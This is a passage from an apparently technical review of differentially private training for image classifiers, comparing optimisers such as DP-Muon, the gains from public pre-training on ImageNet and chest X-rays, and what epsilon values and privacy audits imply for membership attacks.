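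It is unclear how much of the 38.1% is due to the optimiser. On CIFAR-10, DP-MicroAdam beat DP-SGD by only 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points at ε = 4, 6 and 8, and was 1.9 points worse at ε = 2. On ImageNet, Hudişteanu and colleagues compare it with the 32.4% run, which used a different network. A DP-SGD run with their WRN-16-4 and the same data augmentation would isolate the optimiser's effect. DP-MicroAdam has the practical advantage of needing little tuning. Hudişteanu and colleagues used Adam's default settings, while the 39.2% record depended on an extensive search.

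### DP-Muon

A layer's gradient, like its weights, is a table of numbers, or matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In image networks, a few strong patterns make up most of a layer's gradient, but DP-SGD spreads its noise over all possible patterns.

Shanmugam and colleagues measured this in one convolutional layer on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. Before the noise, the gradient's effective rank (roughly, the number of patterns that matter) was 6. Afterwards it was 483. Their optimiser, DP-Muon, tries to recover the useful patterns:

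1. Clip the gradients and add noise as in DP-SGD.
2. Average the noisy gradients over recent steps.
3. Replace each layer's average with the matrix that has the same patterns, all at strength 1.
4. Move the weights along that matrix.

Like DP-MicroAdam, it uses only gradients that already contain noise, so it does not change ε. Step 3 takes five rounds of matrix multiplication, and the extra time and memory are modest.

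The method can work only if the strongest pattern of the true gradient survives the noise. Let a layer's gradient have m rows and n columns, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of its two strongest patterns. The strongest pattern in the noise has strength of at most about σC(√m + √n)/B, so Shanmugam and colleagues require

$$B > \frac{\sigma C(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})}{s_1 - s_2}.$$

For a ResNet-18 layer with 512 rows and 4,608 columns, √m + √n is about 90, and the measured gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$ was 0.27. With a batch size of 256, σ was 0.88, so the condition requires a batch size of about 293 and fails. With a batch size of 512, σ was 1.08, so the condition requires about 360 and holds. This fits the finding that DP-Muon needs large batches. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-16-4 at ε = 4, DP-Muon reached 39.0% accuracy with batches of 256, compared with 39.4% for DP-SGD. With batches of 4,096,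 DP-Muon reached 48.7%, compared with 39.3% for DP-SGD.

The explanation is incomplete, though, because Step 3 also raises every pattern that is pure noise to strength 1, and noisy patterns far outnumber useful ones. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge this and blame it for the weaker results on CIFAR-100. They also list an average clipped gradient of length 1.76 with C = 1, but an average of vectors no longer than 1 cannot be longer than 1.

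On ImageNet, they trained an NF-ResNet-50 with batches of 32,768 for 120 passes, with four copies of each image and three random seeds.

| Optimiser | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 18.5% | 24.6% |
| DP-AdamW | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| DP-Muon | 21.0% | 27.3% |

DP-Muon gained about 2.5 points at both budgets, and its results varied less between seeds. All three optimisers followed the same protocol, so this comparison is better evidence about the optimiser than the DP-MicroAdam comparison.

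However, the DP-SGD baseline at ε = 8 is almost 15 points below the 39.2% that Sander and colleagues got with the same network, batch size and ε. Shanmugam and colleagues do not explain the gap, but their run of 120 passes took only about 4,700 steps, a quarter of the 18,000 in the record run. It also used four copies of each image instead of eight, so it computed about an eighth as many gradients. In the small-scale search by Sander and colleagues, 9,000 steps gave accuracy 7.5 points lower than 18,000 at the same budget, so too few steps could explain a large part of the gap.

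The settings may matter too. Shanmugam and colleagues describe a version of DP-SGD with momentum and a falling learning rate, while Sander and colleagues got their best results with neither. Nobody has tried DP-Muon with the record recipe, so its effect on the record is unknown.

The CIFAR results are a reason for caution about DP-Muon's advantage over DP-SGD. The DP-SGD baseline scored about 39% at ε = 4, while De and colleagues got 71.9% with the same network and budget. Shanmugam and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so larger batches meant fewer steps, which puts DP-SGD at a disadvantage at the batch sizes where DP-Muon does best. On CIFAR-100, DP-Muon won by 4.2 points at the largest batch size, but DP-SGD's best result at any batch size (29.3%) beat DP-Muon's best (25.9%).

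### Using noise and gradients from earlier steps

DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step. Subtracting part of the previous step's noise each time would cancel some of the total. For example, if the noise at step t is $z_t - \tfrac12 z_{t-1}$, where the z's are independent draws, then half of each draw cancels over a long run, and the accumulated noise is half as large.

An attacker who sees every step can partly undo this cancellation. Adding half of the previous step's result to each new step leaves only $z_t$ as noise. An image used once then leaves a trace of length up to C in that step, C/2 in the next, C/4 in the one after, and so on, for a combined length of up to C√(1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.15C. The draws therefore have to be about 15% larger to hide it. The accumulated noise is still about 42% lower than with independent noise, although the noise in each step is 29% higher. When images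 recur hundreds of times, their traces overlap and the required noise grows, so the benefit is smaller.

In the CIFAR comparison described earlier, Kalinin and colleagues tested a method that uses correlated noise of this general kind. None of the ImageNet runs described here used it.

*DiSK* keeps the noise independent and filters the noisy gradients afterwards. It uses a simplified Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate of the true gradient, predicts how it has changed since the last step, and corrects the prediction with the new noisy gradient. This requires an extra forward pass per step and storage for two more arrays the size of the model's weights.

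At ε = 8, the filter raised accuracy from 63% to 75% on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 42% on CIFAR-100, but only from 33.6% to 36.9% on ImageNet. Filtering averages over training steps, so it needs many of them. Shanmugam and colleagues found that at ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, it added almost 10 points with batches of 256 but less than one point with batches of 4,096, which took a sixteenth as many steps. Their best result with batches of 4,096 was 50.3%, using DP-Muon with a simpler filter.

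### Higher scores with a weaker guarantee

Some methods score much higher because they protect less. A guarantee that protects the images but not their labels, like the one behind the 82.96% CIFAR-10 result mentioned earlier, lets training use the labels without noise. In a hospital dataset, the label may be the diagnosis, which is often the most sensitive part of the record.

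## How much does pre-training on public images recover?

On ImageNet, pre-training on public images recovers almost all the accuracy that private training loses. At ε = 8, the best network trained from scratch loses almost 38 points, while the best one that started from public images loses 1.4. Researchers disagree about how much of this recovery counts as private learning, since a network may learn most of what it needs from the public images. The recovery is smaller on X-rays and retinal photographs, which look little like web images.

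The owner first trains a network, without clipping or noise, on images that count as public. The owner then replaces the final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, and continues training on the private images with DP-SGD. The reported ε covers only this second stage, called fine-tuning.

### Why the same noise does less harm

A network pre-trained on public images already has useful features, so it needs fewer private training steps and less noise in each one. At the same budget, each step of an 18,000-step run needs about 134 times as much noise as a single step would. Kurakin and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that already recognised photographs of places and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet. Twelve steps at ε = 10 gave 23.1% accuracy, compared with 0.14% for twelve steps from random weights with almost no noise.

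Training only the final layer also shortens the noise vector. In an NF-ResNet-50, that layer holds about 2 million of the 25.6 million weights, so the noise is about 3.5 times shorter. Training one layer reduces computation too, because the frozen layers produce the same features for an image every time and the owner can store them.

Good features also make the network's representations of images in the same class more similar, so their gradients have more in common. In the earlier illustration, ten similar images that each had 1% of their gradient in a shared direction moved the weights by 0.14 standard deviations of the noise. If good features raised that share to 20%, which is also an invented number, the same ten images would move the weights by 2.7 standard deviations.

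Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, compare training from scratch with fine-tuning through the curvature of the loss. They estimate that, at the best possible learning rate, one step lowers the loss per image in the batch by

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert G\rVert^4}{B\,G^{\top}HG \;+\; \mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma) \;+\; \dfrac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{B\,c^2}} .$$

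Here G is the true gradient, H is the curvature matrix, Σ describes how much gradients vary between images, and c is the average factor by which clipping shrinks a gradient. The first two terms in the denominator also appear in ordinary training, but the third exists only because of the noise. It contains tr(H), the total curvature that determined the damage from noise in the earlier formula.

They measured this curvature while training a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. When training started from random weights, the curvature rose steeply within five passes through the data and stayed high until about the fortieth. When it started from pre-trained weights, the curvature fell quickly, so the same noise slowed training much less. The formula assumes that clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction. This is not always true, but in their tests clipping without noise barely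 slowed training.

### From 47.9% to 88.5% on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues pre-trained their ResNet-18 on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of landscapes and buildings. Unlike ImageNet, it has no pictures of animals, so they considered the pair a reasonable stand-in for real public and private datasets. All the runs below used ε = 10 and 70 passes through ImageNet. "Last group" means they froze the first three of the network's four groups of layers and trained the rest.

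| Batch size | Steps | Last group and final layer | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 22,000 | 40.7% | 36.9% |
| 16,384 | 5,500 | 45.0% | 37.7% |
| 65,536 | 1,400 | 47.9% | 38.0% |
| 262,144 | 340 | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| about a million | 85 | 18.4% | 34.7% |

With a fixed number of passes over the data, larger batches reduce the noise but allow fewer steps. Training only the final layer takes few steps, but accuracy levels off near 38%, probably because features learned from images of places limit how well the layer can separate ImageNet's classes. Training the last group of layers as well lets the network adapt its features, but takes more steps. The best result, 47.9%, is 23 points below a ResNet-18 trained without privacy.

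Much larger public datasets closed most of that gap. De and colleagues used JFT-300M and JFT-4B, Google's internal collections of 300 million and 4 billion labelled images. After pre-training on JFT-300M, an NF-ResNet-50 reached 75.4% on ImageNet at ε = 8 when they fine-tuned only its final layer. The same network set the from-scratch record of 39.2% at the same ε, and it reaches 76.8% without privacy. A 200-layer version reached 79.9%.

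Mehta, Thakurta and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, fine-tuned ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer pre-trained on JFT-4B, with a single update. They set the weights of its new final layer to zero and computed the update from all the ImageNet training images at once. The model reached 81.7% accuracy for ε between 4 and 10, and 81.1% at ε = 1.

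The zero weights explain how one step can be enough. With plain gradient descent, the step gives each class a set of weights proportional to the noisy sum of the features of its own images, plus a part that is the same for every class. The network then assigns a test image to the class whose training images it most resembles. The learning rate scales the signal and the noise together, so it doesn't change which class wins. With the usual random starting weights, accuracy fell to chance. (Their optimiser also rescales each weight, so the real step is a little more complicated.)

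The table gives the main results. NFNet-F3 comes from De and colleagues, and the even larger NFNet-F7+ from Berrada and colleagues.

| Network | Public images | ε | Private fine-tuning | Fine-tuning without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 10 | 47.9% | – |
| NF-ResNet-50 | JFT-300M | 8 | 75.4% | – |
| ViT-H/14 | JFT-4B | 1 | 81.1% | 86.9% |
| NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | 0.1 | 77.6% | 88.5% |
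| NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | 0.5 | 83.8% | 88.5% |
| NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | 8 | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | 1 | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | 8 | 88.5% | 89.9% |

Even at ε = 0.1, where the guarantee leaves an attacker almost no better off than guessing, NFNet-F3 is more accurate than an NF-ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without privacy. Raising ε to 8 adds only 9 points of accuracy.

Noise accounts for only part of the gap in the ViT-H/14 row. With batches of about a million images, Mehta and colleagues got 82.5% from the same network without privacy and 81.0% at ε = 10. The row's non-private accuracy of 86.9% comes from ordinary batches of 512, which allow far more steps.

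Whether to freeze most of the network depends on the privacy budget as well as the data. On ImageNet, De and colleagues found that training only the final layer worked slightly better than training the whole network. They also pre-trained a WRN-28-10 on shrunken ImageNet images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. At ε = 1, training only the final layer gave 70.3% accuracy, against 67.4% for the whole network. At ε = 8, training the whole network was better, with 81.8% against 77.6%. Both ε = 8 results are far above the 24.7% that Kalinin and colleagues got on CIFAR-100 from scratch at the same budget, though their recipe was weaker.

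### Are web images public?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, question whether a model pre-trained on a large scrape of the web should count as differentially private. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning images, so a person whose photograph is in JFT-4B gets no protection, even when the reported ε is 0.5. They warn that advertising such models as private could harm people and erode public trust in differential privacy. They add that pre-training has helped most with the largest models, which people cannot run on their own devices, so users must send their images to somebody else's computer.

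Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual benchmarks show how well public pre-training works for sensitive data. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain images of everyday objects, which are common on the web, while sensitive images such as medical scans may be rare there.

The public and private datasets can also contain the same images. If a private image is in the public set, pre-training has already used it without noise, and ε is not a useful measure of that image's privacy. De and colleagues removed exact and near copies of ImageNet images from JFT, as did Mehta and colleagues. But De and colleagues first used a version of JFT-300M that excluded copies of ImageNet's validation images and not of its training images. Several results improved when they repeated the work on a properly filtered set, which they attribute to the filter also removing low-quality images.

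Removing copies of ImageNet images from the pre-training data still leaves other photographs of the same kinds of object. JFT-300M has about 18,000 classes and JFT-4B about 30,000, which probably include most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

CLIP models give a rough idea of how much public images alone can achieve. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on captioned images from the web, so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short description of each class and picks the one whose features are closest to the image's. This method, called zero-shot classification, uses no private images, so its ε is 0.

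OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. In 2023, its developers reported that the ViT-G/14 model, trained on about two billion captioned web images from LAION-2B, classifies 80.1% of ImageNet's test images correctly without fine-tuning. That accuracy is higher than NFNet-F3's at ε = 0.1, one point below the single-step result at ε = 1, and less than 7 points below NFNet-F3's at ε = 8.

The two scores come from different networks and public datasets, so the difference between them doesn't measure exactly what private training adds. LAION-2B may also contain copies of ImageNet photographs, which would inflate the zero-shot score. Still, a large part of the fine-tuned accuracy does not come from private training. The private images mainly adapt the public features to ImageNet's categories.

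Berrada and colleagues reply that leaving the pre-training data outside the guarantee is not a major limitation. They argue that non-sensitive datasets are widely available and need not resemble the private images, though people have to compile them with care. Their results on Places-365, which served as the private dataset, support this argument. At ε = 8, an NFNet-F3 pre-trained on JFT reached 58.2% accuracy, compared with 60.8% without privacy. With ImageNet-21K, a smaller, public collection of 14 million images, it still reached 56.6%.

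Mokhtari and colleagues propose reporting results separately by the public data used (none, ImageNet, LAION-2B or "anything goes") and listing the best zero-shot score as an entry at ε = 0. Without that entry, someone could announce a private record that a zero-shot model already beats. They also point out that a high zero-shot score does not solve the problem of private learning, because law, ethics, safety or cost may rule out using a large uncurated scrape.

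### X-rays and retinal images

Experiments on medical images test both sides of this argument. Scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

Berrada and colleagues pre-trained an NFNet-F0 on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays. On CheXpert it scored 89.2 at ε = 8 and 86.3 at ε = 1, compared with 90.0 without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR it scored 79.5 at ε = 8 and 76.4 at ε = 1, compared with 81.1 without privacy. Pre-training on photographs of everyday objects therefore worked well for X-rays, at least for this network.

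Mokhtari and colleagues compared several starting points on CheXpert and on EyePACS, which has 35,126 training photographs of the retina, each graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale.

| Starting point | CheXpert, ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy | EyePACS, ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, random weights | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Fixed ScatterNet filters, small convolutional network | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
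| Wide ResNet, pre-trained on ImageNet | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 features, small classifier | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

On EyePACS, pre-training on ImageNet raised the Wide ResNet's score by 23 points at ε = 8. On CheXpert the gain was 4 points, and at ε = 1 the pre-trained network was no better than ScatterNet's fixed filters, which use no public images. Without privacy, pre-training made almost no difference on CheXpert, so nearly all its benefit there came from making the privacy noise less harmful.

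In zero-shot classification, the OpenCLIP model that gets 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet scored 59.1 on CheXpert and 50.7 on EyePACS, which is close to guessing. The fine-tuned networks therefore learned about the diseases mostly from the private images. In this respect, medical data are a fairer test of private learning than ImageNet.

The recipe that works on CIFAR-10 did not transfer well either. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS, and training on several augmented copies of each image tended to lower the EyePACS scores. One possible reason is that all runs lasted 20 passes over the data, so larger batches left few training steps on EyePACS, which is much smaller than CheXpert.

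The training recipe and the network also matter a lot. On CheXpert at ε = 8, the pre-trained Wide ResNet scored 82.6 and Berrada's NFNet-F0 scored 89.2, although both were pre-trained on everyday photographs. The NFNet-F0 had a larger public dataset, larger pre-training images and much more tuning.

### Which public images help most?

A network can learn from public images by predicting their labels, or without labels by relating different views of the same image, which is one kind of self-supervised learning. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, tested whether this choice matters more than what the images show. They fine-tuned the same network, a ConvNeXt-Small with about 50 million weights, from five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The table gives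 the average AUC over the five datasets.

| Starting point | ε ≤ 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 52.1 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 66.8 | 84.6 |
| DINOv3: 1.7 billion web images, without labels | 73.2 | 85.7 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels, pre-trained privately | 77.2 | 84.4 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels | 82.1 | 87.1 |

Supervised pre-training on X-rays instead of ImageNet added 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1 and 2.6 points without privacy. Pre-training on natural images with self-supervision instead of labels added 6.4 points at ε ≤ 1 and 1.2 points without privacy. Pre-training on X-rays gave the highest score in 24 of the 25 combinations of dataset and privacy setting.

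These differences do not isolate the effect of the domain. The X-ray network had already learned to detect the five findings that the test measures, so it could classify them before private training began. In 7 of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after the first pass, and all seven had started from the X-ray network. DINOv3 was also trained on over a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains, so the second difference reflects both the objective and the amount of data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had no self-supervised X-ray model for this network, so they could not test the remaining combination.

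The model pre-trained on ImageNet may also have scored lower than it could have. On CheXpert at ε ≤ 1 it scored 67.2, against 78.5 for the Wide ResNet of Mokhtari and colleagues and 86.3 for Berrada's NFNet-F0. The three groups may have used different test images and labels, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap. Better fine-tuning would probably shrink the advantage of pre-training on X-rays.

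The same study tested one such improvement, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains small matrices added to them. This shortens the noise vector. Across two datasets and two privacy budgets, LoRA raised the scores of models pre-trained on ImageNet by an average of 10.0 points and those of models pre-trained on X-rays by 2.6. It beat full fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. With LoRA, the model pre-trained on X-rays scored 92.5 on VinDr-CXR and 81.0 on CheXpert at ε ≤ 1, within 2.5 points of full fine-tuning without privacy.

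The model pre-trained on X-rays also needed less of the privacy budget. On VinDr-CXR, which has only 12,000 training images, it reached its best score of 90.5 at ε = 0.2. However, the researchers picked the best pass after training ended, so the choice depended on the whole run, and the full run's ε of 1 is the safer figure to quote.

X-ray pre-training's lead shrank when the test data came from a very different hospital. In tests that trained on four datasets and evaluated on the fifth, it led on four of the five at ε ≤ 1. The exception was a dataset collected mostly in intensive care, where ImageNet pre-training scored 67.4 and X-ray pre-training scored 66.2. Matching the type of scan may not be enough if the patients and the labelling differ.

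### Making the pre-training private

The objection about web images no longer applies if the pre-training is itself differentially private. This usually means training from scratch, where noise does the most harm, but web datasets are so large that the noise can be much smaller.

*ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) trained a vision transformer at ε = 8 on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images. It used a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The autoencoder's loss on one image does not depend on the other images in the batch, so it suits DP-SGD. A linear classifier trained on the frozen network's features with ImageNet's labels (a linear probe) reached 55.7% accuracy, about the same as AlexNet trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way.

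Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) raised this to 65.8%, again at ε = 8, in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*. Their model, DP-Cap, learns to caption images. They trained it from scratch on 233 million captioned images, about 180 times as many as ImageNet has.

These scores are much higher than the 39.2% from-scratch record, but they aren't comparable to it because the ε = 8 guarantee protects the LAION images, while ViP's probe used the ImageNet images and labels without any noise. Protecting ImageNet too would require training the classifier privately, which would lower accuracy further. DP-Cap's 65.8% is also 14 points below the zero-shot score of OpenCLIP, which needs no ImageNet labels but was trained on web images without privacy protection.

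A compromise is to make only a small part of the pre-training data public. Bu and colleagues' curvature measurements suggest that noise does the most harm early in training, so their 2024 method trains on the public part first, without noise, and then on the rest with DP-SGD. With 10% of the data public, it reached 41.5% accuracy at ε = 8 on ImageNet-21k, which has about twenty times as many classes as ImageNet. After fine-tuning without privacy, the network reached 55.7% on Places365 and 60.0% on iNaturalist-2021, a set of photographs of species. Bu and colleagues describe these results as on par with standard pre-training.

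Private pre-training may be most useful when the pre-training images are themselves sensitive, as X-rays are. In the chest X-ray study, a network privately pre-trained on 153,255 X-rays (ε = 7.93) later scored about 5 points lower than one pre-trained on the same X-rays without privacy. With private fine-tuning, it still beat ImageNet initialization in all 20 combinations of dataset and privacy budget, and DINOv3 in 18. Its advantage over DINOv3 disappeared when the fine-tuning was not private.

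When fine-tuning uses ε ≤ 1, an X-ray used only in fine-tuning has a much stronger privacy guarantee than one used only in pre-training. If the same X-ray were used in both stages, basic composition would add the two budgets, for a total ε of up to 8.93.

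## How much privacy do the usual epsilon values give?

At ε = 8, the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 recipes protect a training image about equally well, and much better than you would expect from the factor of e⁸ ≈ 2,981. An attacker whose test gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time can detect a given training image at most about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes random batches, no tuning on the private images and one image per person. The best-known published runs do not meet all three assumptions.

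### Where the habit of ε ≤ 10 comes from

Analysts who publish simple statistics, such as the average of a database column, usually keep ε below 1. Deep-learning researchers relaxed this limit to about 10. Ponomareva and colleagues call the looser limit widely used but undocumented, and they justify it mostly by accuracy, since complex models still work acceptably near ε = 10. They concede that the guarantee might look dubious at that level, because one image can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of 22,026. Their guide sorts budgets into three tiers and recommends choosing the lowest tier possible.

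| ε | What the guarantee offers |
|---|---|
| up to 1 | strong protection from the proof alone, often at a large cost in accuracy |
| up to 10 | a reasonable level of anonymity for many applications |
| above 10 | little or no formal protection, so the owner may need other evidence before release, such as resistance to attacks |

The tiers apply only if a record covers everything one person contributed, or if each person contributed only one example. An ε of 8 for single images therefore belongs in the middle tier only if no one contributed more than one image.

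Vision research has used similar values since 2016, when Abadi and colleagues reported MNIST results at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8. Mokhtari and colleagues chose 1, 3, 5 and 8 as standard values so that papers could be compared, since it is unclear whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better than 95% at ε = 2. They propose setting δ to the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/N. For ImageNet that is 10⁻⁷, which would raise the ε of the 32.4% run from 8 to about 8.5.

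Organisations that have deployed differential privacy report similar numbers, but their records are usually larger than one image. Ponomareva and colleagues list these cases:

| Organisation and use | ε | What one record covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, demonstration data | 12.2 | a person |
| Facebook, changes in mobility | 2 | one user's data for one day |
| Apple, data from phones and computers | 2 to 16 | one user's data for one day |
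| Microsoft, machine learning | 4 | a user's contributions over six months |
| Google, Spanish next-word prediction on its keyboard | 8.9 | all the examples on one device |

In 2023, Google's keyboard model was the only launched model they knew of that had been trained on private data and had a public guarantee. Google derived its ε from a more precise figure, ρ = 0.81, which plays the same role as η² in the earlier formulas. The ImageNet recipe has η² ≈ 0.94, so the keyboard model gives slightly stronger protection despite its larger ε. It also protects a whole device's data.

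In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its guidelines on differential privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) arranges the factors that determine how much privacy a guarantee provides into a pyramid. It also describes "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. The guidelines are meant to help organisations judge privacy claims, and NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

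### What ε = 8 lets an attacker do

An attacker testing whether an image was in a network's training set can wrongly conclude that it was, or fail to detect that it was. The false alarm rate is the share of networks trained without the image that test positive, and the detection rate is the share of networks trained with the image that test positive.

At ε = 8, the inequality limits the detection rate to 2,981 times the false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, that limit is 298%, so it has no effect. Applying the inequality to the test's negative answers lowers the limit to 99.97%, which still allows almost perfect detection.

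The Gaussian approximation gives a much tighter limit. As before, the attacker is comparing two bell curves μ = q√S/σ standard deviations apart, and μ is 1.37 for both recipes. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, the attacker can flag an image only when the evidence is more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average from noise alone. If the image was in the data, the average is 1.37 standard deviations higher, so the evidence must be more than 1.72 above that average, which happens 4.3% of the time. In general, the limit is Φ(μ − z), as in the earlier calculation for unguessable labels, with z now set by the false alarm rate.

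The table compares this with the limit from ε alone. The last two columns show the same calculation for De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe at ε = 1, where μ is 0.24.

| False alarms | ε = 8, inequality alone | ε = 8, Gaussian | ε = 1, inequality alone | ε = 1, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 54% | 27% | 15% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 17% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 4.3% | 0.27% | 0.22% |
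| 0.01% | 30% | 0.9% | 0.027% | 0.025% |

The inequality describes the guarantee fairly well at ε = 1 but greatly understates it at ε = 8. Even so, at a 0.1% false alarm rate, the recipe for ε = 8 allows about 20 times as many detections as the recipe for ε = 1.

The harm from a 4.3% detection rate depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidate images were in the training set, and all of them are as easy to detect as the worst case allows. The attacker would correctly flag about 21 images and wrongly flag at most one, so nearly every flagged image would be a real training image. If only 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in the training set, the attacker would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 99. If a single image were equally likely to be in the training set or not, the best attacker would guess correctly about 75% of the time.

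The bell-curve limit is an approximation, not a proof. Replacing q²/σ² with the exact privacy loss of a step at order 2 raises μ to 1.43 for ImageNet and 1.40 for CIFAR-10, and raises the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms to just under 5%. The two recipes still give almost the same protection, although accuracy is 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 32.4% on ImageNet.

### What audits find

An audit attacks the training procedure to see how much it leaks. If a test has false alarm rate a and misses a share b of the images that were in the data, then any valid ε must be at least

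$$\ln\!\left(\frac{1-b-\delta}{a}\right).$$

An audit therefore gives a lower limit on ε, while the accountant gives an upper one. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, the proof or the code is wrong.

De and colleagues audited their own code with a small network on MNIST:

1. They trained on a dataset with and without one extra image. They tried random noise, a blank image and mislabelled digits, and the blank image was consistently the easiest to detect.
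2. For each choice of settings, they trained 1,000 networks with the image and 1,000 without it, always from the same starting weights, and recorded the loss on that image. They kept the settings that separated the two groups best.
3. They trained another 500,000 networks with the image and 500,000 without it.
4. They used 10,000 networks from each group to choose a threshold on the loss, and the remaining 980,000 to measure the error rates.

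They repeated this for a full-size dataset and for one with only 100 images. Each limit below holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Stated ε | Lower limit, 60,000 images | Lower limit, 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 2.46 |
| 8 | 2.15 | 4.33 |

The audit found no violation. At a stated ε of 8 with 60,000 images, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 31 percentage points at the chosen threshold, less than the roughly 51 points that a μ of 1.37 would allow. The attack did better on the small dataset, probably because each image was in about 64% of the batches there, so sampling did little to hide it.

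The real ε could be as high as 8, because 2.15 is only a lower limit that a better attack could raise. De and colleagues note that a more unusual dataset, such as one of identical images, might have revealed more. They chose MNIST because they wanted to find mistakes in the code, including the image preparation steps. This kind of audit is impractical for the ImageNet recipe, since a single run takes days on dozens of GPUs.

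Ponomareva and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that audits measure leakage close to the limit set by ε when the attacker sees every training update. When the attacker sees only the final model's predictions, the measured leakage stays far below that limit, even under strong attacks. Newer methods can audit a procedure by training a single model, which makes audits of large networks more realistic. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that an ε between 1 and 10 might be acceptable for a model that only answers queries, if the strongest known audit finds an ε ten times smaller.

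### Does a very large ε still protect?

Some researchers argue that even a very large ε is worth having. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) evaluated models at several privacy budgets, using both theoretical limits on risk and real attempts to reconstruct training images. They found that very large budgets can make reconstruction impossible while barely lowering accuracy, and concluded that using no differential privacy on sensitive data is negligent.

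Ponomareva and colleagues collected earlier experiments with similar results. In one, an ε between 100 and 10,000 made a reconstruction attack much less effective with almost no loss of accuracy. In another, training a language model at ε = 320 reduced the success of attacks that extract training text by a factor of 15. In a third, a language model memorised much less even at ε = 10⁹.

Reconstruction is hard because the attacker has to find one answer among a vast number. Suppose a training image shows a random 30-digit number. A blind guess has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being right. At ε = 50, ignoring δ, training on the image can multiply that chance by at most 5 × 10²¹, which raises it to about 1 in 200 million. But a blind guess about whether the image was in the training data is already right half the time, so the guarantee at ε = 50 offers practically no protection against that attack.

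Membership in a dataset can itself be the secret, for example when every patient in it has cancer. Ponomareva and colleagues cite evidence that training with a large ε sometimes protects against membership attacks no better than dropout or weight penalties, which are ordinary ways to reduce overfitting and need no extra computation. Clipping alone also weakens many of these attacks. So some of the protection at a huge ε may come from clipping and reduced overfitting, which the privacy proof doesn't cover. Better attacks may also succeed later where today's fail, whereas a small ε limits both.

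The argument for large budgets also depends on accuracy falling only slightly, which is not guaranteed on ImageNet. The ResNet-18 runs of Kurakin and colleagues still lost 13 points of accuracy at ε ≈ 10⁷ and 3 points at ε = 10⁹.

Ponomareva and colleagues consider any finite ε better than none, partly because it lets an owner measure later improvements. However, they do not accept an ε above 10 as sufficient evidence of anonymity.

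### Tuning that ε leaves out

De and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning in their ε, so that they could study thoroughly how the settings affect accuracy. This is harmless for ImageNet, but a hospital that followed the same procedure on patient data could not claim the same ε.

The bell-curve calculation shows how large the omitted privacy loss could be. Each full-scale trial on the private images gives the attacker more information about them, and μ grows with the square root of the number of trials.

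| Full-scale ImageNet runs counted | Adding up the ε's | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 80 | about 32 |
| 100 | 800 | about 167 |

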